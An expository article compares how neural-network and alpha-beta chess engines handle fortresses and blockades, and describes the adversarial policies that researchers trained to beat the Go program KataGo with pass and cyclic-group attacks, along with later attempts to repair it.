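The calculation ignores the best alternative's bonus, which is tiny by then. It would be about 0.004 if that move had a prior of 0.6 and nearly all the visits. The calculation also keeps c and the gap of 0.3 fixed. AlphaZero's c rises slowly during a search, which would make the engine first try the move sooner, and engines differ in the value they give an untried move. N counts only simulations that reach the position where the player has to find the move. If that position comes later in the line and gets a tenth of the simulations, the engine needs about 900,000 in total.

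Alpha-beta search examines every legal move in the current position at least shallowly, so it is much less likely than MCTS to miss a short combination that starts with a strange move. MCTS can follow a natural-looking plan far ahead because it searches the alternatives so little.

### One error of each kind

In game 61 of the TCEC final in May 2019, Leela, playing Black, correctly evaluated a position that Stockfish got wrong. Leela's evaluation changed in a single move from roughly equal to a Black advantage of more than a pawn, but Stockfish's didn't turn in Black's favour until 15 moves later. Leela won. Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation at the time.

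Fluri and colleagues give an example of the opposite error from a master-level game. Searching 400 nodes, Leela recommended moving a black rook to e8 and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move had given White a chance to checkmate. They don't report Stockfish's evaluation of this position, so the example doesn't directly compare the two engines. But alpha-beta search is especially good at finding forced checkmates, because it checks even those replies by the opponent that look unlikely.

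A low prior for White's mating reply would explain the mistake. With the same c and the same gap of 0.3, the search would never have tried a reply with a prior below 0.75%, even if all 400 simulations had gone to the rook move. Fluri and colleagues don't give the priors, so this explanation is a guess.

### Checking an engine against itself

Such errors are hard to count when no player is strong enough to say what the right evaluation is. Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing an engine's evaluations of two positions that must have the same value. If the evaluations differ widely, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

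They made four comparisons:

- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should hardly change after the engine's own choice of move. A small change is legitimate, since less of the game is left to predict.
- **Swapped colours.** If White and Black exchange positions, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
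- **Turned boards.** Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

For the first three checks, the researchers gave Leela 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the last check they randomly generated 200,000, each with the same four pieces on both sides. They then ran the checks on Stockfish 15.1, with and without its network. The version without the network was so slow that they used only 200,000 positions for each check.

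Both engines' evaluations ran from −1 to 1. This table shows how often two evaluations differed by more than 0.25, or an eighth of a point in a game's expected score.

| Check | Leela | Stockfish with network | Stockfish without network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced moves | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Recommended moves | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Swapped colours | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Turned boards | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

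Leela's lower figures don't show that it is more reliable. Stockfish gives its evaluations in pawns, so Fluri and colleagues used its built-in formula to convert them into chances of winning, drawing and losing. The formula gives a certain win once a win is likely enough, while Leela gives one only if it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish's evaluations therefore reach the ends of the scale more easily, which makes the differences between them larger.

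Leela also has an advantage in the colour-swapping check. Its developers flip the board so that the network always receives it from the side of the player to move. A position and its colour-swapped copy therefore give the network almost the same input, which probably explains most of the 0.01%. Leela did worst on rotated and reflected boards. The random positions may have been unlike those in its training, but this check also used the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, which made a large difference more likely.

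The two versions of Stockfish are easier to compare because the same formula converts both their scores. The version with the old evaluation was more consistent in the table, but it searched about 50 times as many nodes. When Fluri and colleagues limited it to 81,000 nodes, the same as the neural-network version, it was about as inconsistent as that version or worse. They take this as slight evidence that extra search matters more for consistency than a better evaluation does.

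More search also made Leela more consistent. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.1 after its recommended move in 32.9% of positions with a single node, 2.6% with 400 and 0.5% with 3,200. But large errors remained. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, Fluri and colleagues repeatedly altered the pawnless positions and kept those that gave the largest differences in evaluation. This raised the share of positions with differences above 0.75 from about 1 in 10,000 to between 8 and 20 in 10,000.

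These checks can't find an error that an engine makes consistently. An engine that wrongly gives Black a huge lead in Penrose's position will probably pass, because it will give White the same lead when the colours are swapped. The checks also don't identify a blind spot, because the failures they find may share no feature that a player could recognise and aim for.

### The two designs in 2026

Leela's developers have since replaced its network with a transformer. The old network, like the Go networks, combined information only from neighbouring squares in each layer. The transformer can connect any two squares in one layer, so a bishop in one corner can immediately affect the evaluation of the opposite corner. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra component that adjusts these connections to the position. For a square with a rook on it, for example, it can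 emphasise the squares a rook's move away.

Monroe and colleagues compared Leela using an older network with Leela using a newer transformer of about the same size. The transformer made the full engine more than 100 rating points stronger at each of three speeds of play. They also tested both networks, without search, on 10,000 puzzles. The older network's most probable move was correct in 82.1% of them, compared with 93.5% for the transformer. The transformer should therefore give correct moves very low priors less often than the older network did.

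The transformer did better still, at 97.2%, when it evaluated the position after every legal move and picked the move with the best result. So in some puzzles, the value output correctly favoured a winning move that the policy output had ranked too low. MCTS should solve these puzzles as soon as it tries the move. The remaining 2.8% are more likely to need real calculation.

Leela with a transformer has beaten Stockfish in some shorter TCEC events, including the final of a knockout cup, but it hasn't won the main championship since 2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Stockfish's twelve consecutive titles up to April 2026, ten of them won in finals against Leela. Stockfish won the first of the twelve titles shortly before it added its neural network, so the network wasn't the only reason for its success.

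*TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) reports that Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each of its six finals against Stockfish between 2022 and 2025. By the rating formula, Stockfish was about 15 to 60 rating points stronger. The score in a 100-game match has a margin of error of six or seven points either way, so the closest finals could have gone to either engine, but the whole series clearly favours Stockfish. The results also depend on the hardware, since Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

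Leela did not reach the 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59–41. Both finalists were alpha-beta engines with small, fast networks. Leela had scored half the points against Stockfish in the qualifying division, but Blass disregards that result because they played so few games.

The biggest remaining difference is in the search. Stockfish examines far more positions than Leela and relies on shortcuts that can fail in zugzwang or make it take longer to find a quiet move. Leela depends on its policy network to direct its search to the right positions. If the two engines disagree sharply about a position, at least one is wrong, and the kind of position may suggest which.

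Stockfish's and Leela's evaluations have become more alike. Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation completely in 2023, and they have trained its network on data from Leela. Agreement between the two engines is weaker evidence that an evaluation is correct than it was in 2019, because both may have learned the same mistake. Ben-Moshe and Genesove write that the 2020 network almost entirely removed players' doubts about engines in closed positions, but their study didn't test whether that trust was justified. In 2018, the Leela project had hoped that neural networks would handle locked positions better, but it found that Leela shuffled its pieces perhaps even more than the older engines did.

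## Fortress tests on neural-network chess engines, 2021 to 2026

The Leela project's disappointment in 2018 came from watching games. In 2021, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks more directly, on a collection of fortresses. He also added or removed pieces to make near copies of the positions, which helps to show whether an engine responds to the features that matter.

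In one of his positions, Black is to move and has a queen and bishop against a bishop and knight.

```
8  . . . . K . . .
7  . . . . . p . N
6  . . k . . P p B
5  . . . . . . P .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  b . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . q
   a b c d e f g h
```

White draws by walking the king to g7, and Black can't prevent it. Black's bishop moves only on light squares, so it can never attack g7. The queen can check a king there only from a neighbouring square, where White can capture it.

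Zahavy and colleagues report that even the best of Steingrimsson's networks failed some positions after a million simulations. In many cases the search had not explored the right move enough, as usually happens when the network gives a move a low prior. Leela did better when Steingrimsson considered several of its top moves instead of only the first and guided it through the position in stages. In other cases Leela chose the right move but still evaluated the result incorrectly. Steingrimsson suggested that a group of engines with different strengths might solve more fortresses.

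### Two sets of hard positions

Zahavy and colleagues followed up on that suggestion using AlphaZero. They first assembled the two small sets of puzzles on which Stockfish 15 had scored only 51% and 57%.

Most of the 15 puzzles in the Challenge set take several moves, all of which an engine must find. One is the study in which White gives up a bishop and then locks the board with a series of pawn checks. According to ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, a computer playing White will choose the wrong move there and lose.

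The Penrose set has 53 positions, mainly fortresses and other blockades, many of which are near copies of each other. It tests evaluations instead of moves. An engine passes if its evaluation after searching is within a quarter of a point of the true result, where a draw counts as half a point.

The table gives the scores on both sets. Two minutes of Stockfish's time corresponds to a million AlphaZero simulations, and 20 minutes to 100 million. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with more cautious shortcuts and added code for detecting fortresses.

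| Engine | Search per position | Challenge | Penrose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, short training | 1 million simulations | 12% | 4% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 1 million simulations | 29% | 41% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 100 million simulations | 30% | 45% |
| Stockfish 15 | 2 minutes | 47% | 42% |
| Stockfish 15 | 20 minutes | 51% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 2 minutes | 52% | 54% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 20 minutes | 53% | 58% |

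The short training took less than a day instead of a week and produced a much weaker player. AlphaZero's 4% score on the Penrose set is therefore mostly due to the short training. Full training raised that score by 37 percentage points, while searching a hundred times longer added only 4 more.

Crystal's extra code helped most when time was short. With 20 minutes per position, its lead over Stockfish on the Penrose set shrank to the equivalent of one position. Some of these blockades leave so few pieces free to move that a long search may reach a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule.

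All these scores are less impressive when compared with a program that calls every position a draw. It would score 87%, because 46 of the 53 Penrose positions are draws by the answers that Zahavy and colleagues list. The set is good for detecting engines that mistake a draw for a win, but only seven positions could reveal the opposite mistake.

### Practising on the puzzles

To find out why AlphaZero failed, Zahavy and colleagues used the short training but started half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without providing solutions. With a million simulations, its score rose from 11.76% to 76.47% on the Challenge set and from 3.64% to 96.23% on the Penrose set.

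AlphaZero was tested on the same positions it had trained on, so these scores show that its network can represent the right evaluations and that trial and error can find them, but not that it understood fortresses in general. After this training, the network evaluated Penrose's original position as a draw without any search, which is further evidence against Penrose's argument about the limits of computers.

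The remaining failures on the Challenge set came partly from a lack of exploration. If a solution takes several precise moves and the engine never plays the first, it gets no practice at the later ones. Starting some games from the middle of the solutions raised the score to 88.23%. Choosing moves with more randomness early in each training game raised it to 94.11%.

Neither change affected the Penrose score, but a third raised it to 100%. The researchers started some games as if up to 80 half-moves had already passed without a capture or pawn move. A blocked game that started at 80 could be drawn under the fifty-move rule after ten more moves by each side. This made AlphaZero much more likely to learn that the blockade was a draw.

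Zahavy and colleagues also tested AlphaZero on positions it had not practised. When they trained it on 36 positions chosen at random from the Penrose set, it scored 88.24% on the other 17. This score overstates how well it handled new positions, because many of the test positions had near copies in the training group, and calling every position a draw would have scored about as well.

They then held back Penrose's original position and its 16 variants, and trained AlphaZero on the rest of the set. It scored 11.76% on the held-back positions. Fifteen of those 17 are draws, so AlphaZero hadn't learned even the simple rule that strange, blocked positions are usually drawn. It had apparently learned about particular arrangements of pieces and couldn't apply that knowledge to a new one. These tests also used the short training, so a stronger network might generalise better.

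### A team of different players

An engine that learns only from its own games may never train on anything like a Penrose position. Zahavy and colleagues tried to broaden the range of positions AlphaZero trains on by training ten players with different styles. All ten share one network, which receives the board and a label identifying which of the ten is playing. Together, the ten players played as many training games as the ordinary AlphaZero did.

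One player, player 0, tries only to win. The others also earn a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates. Let d be the difference between a player's average piece placement and that of its most similar teammate, and let d₀ be the difference the researchers want. The bonus for a position depends on how closely it matches the player's usual placement instead of the teammate's, multiplied by

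1 − (d/d₀)³.

At half the desired difference, this factor is 0.875, which strongly rewards the player for moving further from its teammate's style. At the desired difference it is zero, so the player can focus on winning. At 1.2 times the desired difference it is about −0.73, which pulls the player back towards that style. Without this limit, players might become different by playing badly.

The players formed different habits. They castled at different times and preferred different moves in common openings, and one often developed a bishop on the edge of its usual pawn formation.

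To solve a puzzle, each player searches separately, and a selection rule picks one player's answer based on the search results. The next table compares this method with ordinary AlphaZero after full training, at 100 million simulations. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the ten players solved it. This is an upper limit, because always choosing the right player would require already knowing the answer. Hard Talkchess is a set of 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts collected over the years.

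| Set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team with selection | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30% | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Penrose | 45% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66% | 68% | 78% | 84% |

The team of ten players improved most clearly on Hard Talkchess. On the Penrose set, player 0's lead over AlphaZero was fewer than three positions, and choosing among the ten players added nothing. These results come from a single training run of each system. Diversity may have helped a little with fortresses, but it didn't come close to solving them.

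Ten players get ten attempts at each puzzle, but the extra attempts alone did not explain the team's gain. On another set of puzzles, Zahavy and colleagues let the best player try repeatedly with different random choices. A diverse team solved more puzzles than that player did in the same number of attempts.

The team was also about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero in games from 74 selected openings. For each opening, the researchers picked a player from the team that had done well with it in other games. Player 0 alone was about 30 points stronger than AlphaZero.

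### One pawn changes the verdict

The near copies in the Penrose set show that an engine's judgement of a blockade can be unstable. Both positions below are draws with White to move. They keep the locked left side of Penrose's original position, but Black has only one of the three bishops and there are some extra pawns.

```
   Stockfish right            Stockfish wrong
8  . . . . . . . .         8  . . . . . . . .
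7  p . . . . . . .         7  p . . . . p . .
6  k p P . . p . .         6  k p P . . p . .
5  q r p . b p . .         5  q r p . b p . .
4  r p P . . p . .         4  r p P . . p . .
3  p P . . . . . .         3  p P . . . . . .
2  P . . . K . . .         2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .         1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h            a b c d e f g h
```

The two positions differ only in the black pawn on f7. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that Stockfish misjudges the position once Black's material advantage passes some threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, because Stockfish also misjudged a version with a second bishop in place of the three pawns in the left diagram, and a bishop is worth about three pawns. As in Penrose's original position, an extra bishop also lets Black avoid repetition for longer, while the pawns soon run out of moves. The pawn on f7 adds both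 material and spare moves, so comparing the two positions can't distinguish between the explanations.

Stockfish made the opposite mistake in another position from the set, scoring a win for White as a draw. A white knight holds a blockade on the left, which leaves the white king free to capture a black pawn on the right and then help a white pawn promote.

These comments come from a web version of Stockfish that wasn't running at full strength. A longer search might correct some of the errors, but that wouldn't help a player who relies on quick online analysis.

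### Leela builds its own fortresses

By 2024, Leela was using fortresses to save games against Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one such game from the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, in which Leela used a transformer network that Monroe and Chalmers had trained. Leela drew from a lost position by building a fortress.

At one point, only a king move to g7 held the draw. Without any search, the largest network that Monroe and Chalmers trained gave this move a probability of 92.8%, so MCTS would try it almost immediately. The network estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance of a loss. Stockfish still scored the position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves.

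Since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied its scores to the likelihood of winning instead of the value of a pawn, so its +7 doesn't mean an advantage of seven pawns. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that a score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of more than 99%.

They also tested a position from another game, in which Leela trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4, and a near copy without the white pawn on b2 that the trap depends on. Their largest network gave the advance a probability of 37% in the original position, more than any other move, but only about 5% in the copy, even though removing the pawn left White with less material. In this example, at least, the network responded to whether the trap would work.

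Leela saved another game in April 2025, this time by giving up its queen, in a match that Stockfish won. McShane (2025) writes in *Man and machine* that Stockfish had evaluated its position as an almost certain win. After the sacrifice, Stockfish, playing White, had no way to get its queen and rooks into Black's position. It manoeuvred for more than 30 moves and gave up a rook in an attempt to break through, but the game was drawn after 132 moves.

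McShane compares this with a 1970 game between two young players, Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. The position in which Guid and Bratko's engines took a queen and allowed a fortress comes from that game. Petrosian also took the queen and had to settle for a draw.

These games show that Leela can judge some fortresses far better than Stockfish, but they don't show how often. The examples were chosen because they were striking, so Leela could still misjudge many other fortresses. The games also don't prove that the transformer was responsible, because that would require testing an older Leela network on the same positions.

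*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026) tested a network trained to imitate moves from standard chess. In unfamiliar positions and variants, the network reliably made legal moves and often found good ones in puzzles, but its strategy was weaker. These results give some reason for caution, though the network did not learn from self-play as Leela's did, and the study was not specifically about fortresses.

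### Stockfish in 2026

Stockfish 18, released in early 2026, may handle fortresses better. Chess Analysis and Chessify's *Stockfish 18 available for online analysis* both list improved fortress detection among its changes, and Chess Analysis attributes it to correction history. The engine records how far its initial evaluations were from its search results, groups these differences by features such as pawn structure, and uses them to adjust its evaluations of similar positions.

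This could help in a blockade once the search starts to reach draws by repetition or the fifty-move rule. The engine would then lower its scores for other positions with the same pawns. Before then, there is little to correct. Chess Analysis also says the developers trained Stockfish on more than 100 billion positions from Leela, so its network may have learned some of Leela's way of evaluating positions.

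Stockfish's developers report that version 18 is up to 46 rating points stronger than version 17, and version 19 up to 44 points stronger than version 18. Fortresses decide too few games to affect ratings noticeably, so these gains say little about how well the engines handle them. Testing both newer versions on the Penrose set would be more informative, especially with more won positions added to detect whether an engine has simply become too quick to call a position drawn.

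## Amateur-level tactics that beat superhuman Go programs, 2022 to 2023

A fortress can stop a chess engine from winning, but it rarely makes the engine lose. In Go, researchers found a weakness that lets much weaker players beat the strongest programs. They found it by training another program solely to beat one of these.

### Why self-play seemed safe

A program that learns by self-play always faces an opponent of its own strength. If the program develops a bad habit, that opponent can learn to exploit it, and further training should then remove the habit. After tens of millions of games, few easy weaknesses should remain.

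This idea had some theoretical support, because idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a Nash equilibrium. In a game like Go, a player at such an equilibrium gets at least the result that perfect play by both sides would give, whatever the opponent does.

Real programs don't meet the conditions of those proofs, and their training can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. If that is right, a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly free of them.

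When Wang and colleagues published the first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), one critic objected that textbooks already explained why simple self-play leaves a program exploitable. The team replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand thought the attack would fail. A discussion of the same title on the web forum LessWrong quotes both the objection and the reply.

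### Two earlier attacks

Once a program stops learning, an attacker can treat it as a fixed part of the game and learn which moves score best against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, did this to a copy of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. In Go, their attacking program learned to win however much search the copy used, but learning took longer when the copy searched more. In chess, the attacking program beat only an early version of the copy. Timbers and colleagues think it never found a way to beat later versions, so it had no wins to learn from.

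In the Go result, the copy of AlphaZero ended games while dead enemy stones were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and counted a win for AlphaZero, but the computer rules left them there. Wang and colleagues report in a later version of the study that the attack won 90% of games against the copy without search and 65% against the copy with 800 visits per move. They estimate that with 800 visits, the copy's strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

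In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested Go programs on single positions instead of whole games. They added one or two stones to positions from existing games without changing the best move or the likely winner. They checked this by giving a strong program 800 simulations and the original best move as a hint. Adding two stones made KataGo, running 50 simulations, choose a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tried.

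In one example, KataGo could have killed a group of white stones and won a lot of territory, but it saved four of its own stones instead. Its policy network gave the right move such a low probability that KataGo didn't discover the move's value in 50 simulations. Amateur players checked a set of the positions and agreed that KataGo's move was obviously worse in 90% of them.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

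Wang and colleagues wanted to win whole games against KataGo under the normal rules. They trained an adversarial policy, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, rather than to play well in general. The adversary could only place stones or pass. It could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it could not see the network's weights.

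KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary played repeatedly against it. The adversary trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The main change was to the search. An ordinary engine's search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The adversary's search uses its own network for its own moves but picks KataGo's replies at random, with the probabilities that KataGo's policy network gives them. Suppose a trap fails against only one reply. An ordinary search that finds that reply will reject the trap. If KataGo's policy network gives the reply a probability of only 5%, the adversary's search will give the trap a 95% chance of success.

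This method predicts KataGo well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. The team also tried running a KataGo search for each predicted reply, which takes far more computation. The team's Go expert found five games in which the adversary lost to KataGo after reaching a winning position. In all five, the adversary found the right move once its predictions of KataGo's replies included enough search, which ranged from 10 to 100,000 visits.

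The adversary's network started with random settings and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the team first matched it against weak versions from early in KataGo's training, which KataGo's developers had published. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. After it reached the latest version, the team increased KataGo's search each time the adversary won 75% of its games, up to 131,072 visits per move.

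The adversary's own network was small. It needed only about a fiftieth as much computation per position as the latest KataGo network.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, describes the strategy. The adversary takes a small corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passes too early, the adversary passes as well, and the game ends.

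This small constructed example shows why KataGo loses. The adversary is Black (X) and KataGo is White (O).

```
7  . . . O . . .
6  . X . O . X .
5  . . . O . . .
4  O O O O O O O
3  X X X X X X X
2  . . . X . . .
1  . . . X . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

The two black stones at the top are dead because White can stop either from making two eyes. Human players would remove them and count 28 points for White and 21 for Black.

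The attack used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which software can apply automatically. Under these rules, every stone left on the board counts as a point for its owner, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The 16 empty points at the top touch both colours, so neither player gets them. If both players pass now, White has 10 points from its stones and Black has 23, so White loses even with the usual bonus for moving second.

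Many Go players dismissed the result. In the LessWrong discussion, several pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people use, and one suggested that KataGo was playing as its human users would want. Lan and colleagues also object that the adversary still loses under realistic scoring.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules they used and that they had turned off its options for playing more like a human. KataGo's version of the rules removes some dead stones automatically, but only if the group around them would survive any number of enemy moves in a row. KataGo's groups in the published examples didn't meet this condition, and neither does White's group in the diagram.

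KataGo's predictions support the team's view. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86. With slightly more search, it calculated that passing was dangerous and didn't pass. One critic on LessWrong then withdrew the claim that the attack worked only because KataGo had trained under different rules.

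The pass attack therefore exposed a real error, but one that mattered little in practice. Even when the adversary predicted KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used eight visits to 8% when it used 16. The attack also took little skill, since a program that played random moves as near the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search.

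The team then blocked the attack by allowing KataGo to pass only if it had no legal moves outside its own permanently safe territory. The modified KataGo won all 1,000 of its games against the pass adversary. It also won about 46% of its games against the original KataGo, so the change weakened it only slightly.

The block sometimes forced the modified KataGo to play in a seki, where neither player should move, and lose its stones. One trial adversary learned to set up these positions, but it lost to the original KataGo. The team tested its next main adversary against both versions to rule out wins of this kind.

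### The cyclic attack

That adversary, trained against the modified KataGo, wins by capturing a cyclic group, a group whose stones form a closed loop around other stones. This simplified position shows the last step, with KataGo as Black.

```
9  . . . . . . . . .
8  . O O O O O O O .
7  . O X X X X X O .
6  . O X O O . X O .
5  . O X O O O X O .
4  . O X O O O X O .
3  . O X X X X X O .
2  . O O O O O O O .
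1  . . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H J
```

The black ring has one liberty left, at F6, so White can play there and capture all 16 stones. If it were Black's turn, Black could play F6, capture the eight white stones inside and have enough room to make two eyes.

Setting up such a capture takes much longer. In the game where KataGo could have saved its group until move 189, the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board at move 20. A Go player would normally consider such a group dead. Elsewhere, the adversary mostly played close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The team suspects this helped later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that ignoring moves there seemed safe.

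At move 74, the adversary started using its "dead" stones to help surround the black group around them. By then KataGo was forming a ring that connected back to itself. The adversary closed in from outside until move 189 made the capture certain. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo was too far behind to recover.

In most of these games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. David Wu, KataGo's author, suspects that its network counts the same liberties more than once when a group forms a loop.

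Midway through training, before it learned this method, the adversary attacked any large group that was short of liberties and surrounded it with stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and then lost both. But KataGo could usually save its groups until the last move, so a moderate amount of search was enough to stop the attack.

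The adversary later switched mainly to rings, and towards the end of training it learned to set traps that became inescapable earlier. The team's expert examined 25 wins by an older adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before in the second. KataGo therefore had to search further ahead against the final adversary to find the danger in time.

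### How well the attack works

The table gives the adversary's results against the original KataGo, which was free to pass. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Against the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of its games, so its success didn't depend on the block.

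The last two rows come from small samples. The attacker's true win rate against KataGo at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so it is hard to tell how much the extra search helped. But KataGo still lost most of those games, even though ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The team also took five games KataGo had lost, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

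FAR AI lists ten games between the adversary and the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up so much of the board that the result depends almost entirely on whether it captures the ring.

Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Each game took a lot of computing power because KataGo was searching so heavily by the end of the adversary's training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of its games against the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits.

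### Beating KataGo but losing to novices

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also opened it to the public on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

Elo ratings can't describe a loop like this. Under the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating is about 4,500 with 512 visits and higher with 4,096, so the adversary's rating would be above 5,100, and a novice would have practically no chance against it.

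The loop shows that the adversary isn't simply a stronger Go program than KataGo. The games against people were an imperfect test, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's. But the team doubts that better predictions would have changed the results much, since the adversary also did poorly against some unfamiliar versions of KataGo.

### Other programs and human players

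The same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero (8 of 132) and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo (5 of 142). Both programs used enough search to be superhuman. The adversary had never trained against either, and its search still predicted their moves with KataGo's network. These win rates are low, but a normal player at the adversary's level would probably win almost no games. The wins fit lightvector's earlier finding that other programs misjudged cyclic groups.

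Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, beat a KataGo bot by hand in 14 of 15 games. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking.

Pelrine also beat that bot after giving it three, five and finally nine handicap stones, which are extra stones the weaker player starts with on the board. A professional with a nine-stone handicap would beat almost any opponent, human or machine.

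He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Against KataGo, he had placed the stones for the inside group by move 36. By move 95 he had set up a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could no longer save it and resigned.

His game against Leela Zero was riskier. At one point he passed up a safe connecting move to try to surround the ring. When he succeeded, Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the groups around the ring, but it didn't, and it resigned after move 199.

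Pelrine said that learning the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", as quoted by Mezha.Media. Other players have since used it against several programs, including China's FineArt. Their success is good evidence of a blind spot, because they were applying a general idea to new games, not repeating a memorised sequence. But the attacker still needs some skill at ordinary Go, to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

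### A simple task that KataGo gets wrong

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand that is easy for people but not for KataGo. Black has several separate groups around a large white one. Two empty points lie between each neighbouring pair of black groups, and Black can connect the pair by playing on either, so if White takes one, Black only has to take the other. Once all the black groups are connected, Black can capture the white group and win.

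When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the time. The team suspects this is because Black has to follow the rule without a mistake for a long time. For example, if Black had to answer 20 threats and answered each correctly 97.5% of the time, it would get all 20 right in only about 60% of games.

The position looks nothing like one from a normal game, so an opponent can't use it to beat KataGo. But it shows that KataGo can fail to apply a simple rule consistently even without a cyclic group or an opponent trained to exploit it.

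### Are these programs still superhuman?

The title of the team's paper called KataGo "professional-level" in the first version and "superhuman" in the later version, which added the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best human players at roughly 128 visits per move, far fewer than it used in most of the games it lost to the cyclic attack.

Some readers argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet, because strong players could now beat the best ones almost every time. They didn't think it mattered that a computer had found the weakness, since players often use computers to prepare for human opponents too. Pelrine still had to understand the idea and choose every move himself.

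Others replied that he had relied on a discovery that took a million games against an opponent that couldn't learn. No human champion faces that kind of preparation. KataGo had also been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

Unlimited practice against a perfect copy of a human champion would probably reveal weaknesses too, but it seems unlikely to reveal one so simple that a much weaker player could use it to win nearly every game. A human champion who lost this way would also look out for the same trick next time, whereas KataGo's network changes only when its developers retrain it.

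KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it is stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, where large rings in danger of capture hardly ever arise, even though a human can reliably beat it.

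## Attempts to repair the Go programs, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, David Wu tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Online Go players kept finding other kinds of vulnerable ring, and Wu added positions with those too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share eventually grew to a few tenths of a percent.

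At first, KataGo improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. Wu, who posts as lightvector, expected each new network to recognize the danger earlier in the game. Once a network evaluates the final positions correctly, a search that starts a little earlier can find the danger, and the next network learns from that search. In the meantime, he thought KataGo was "probably still quite exploitable" by anyone who made the capture inevitable early enough.

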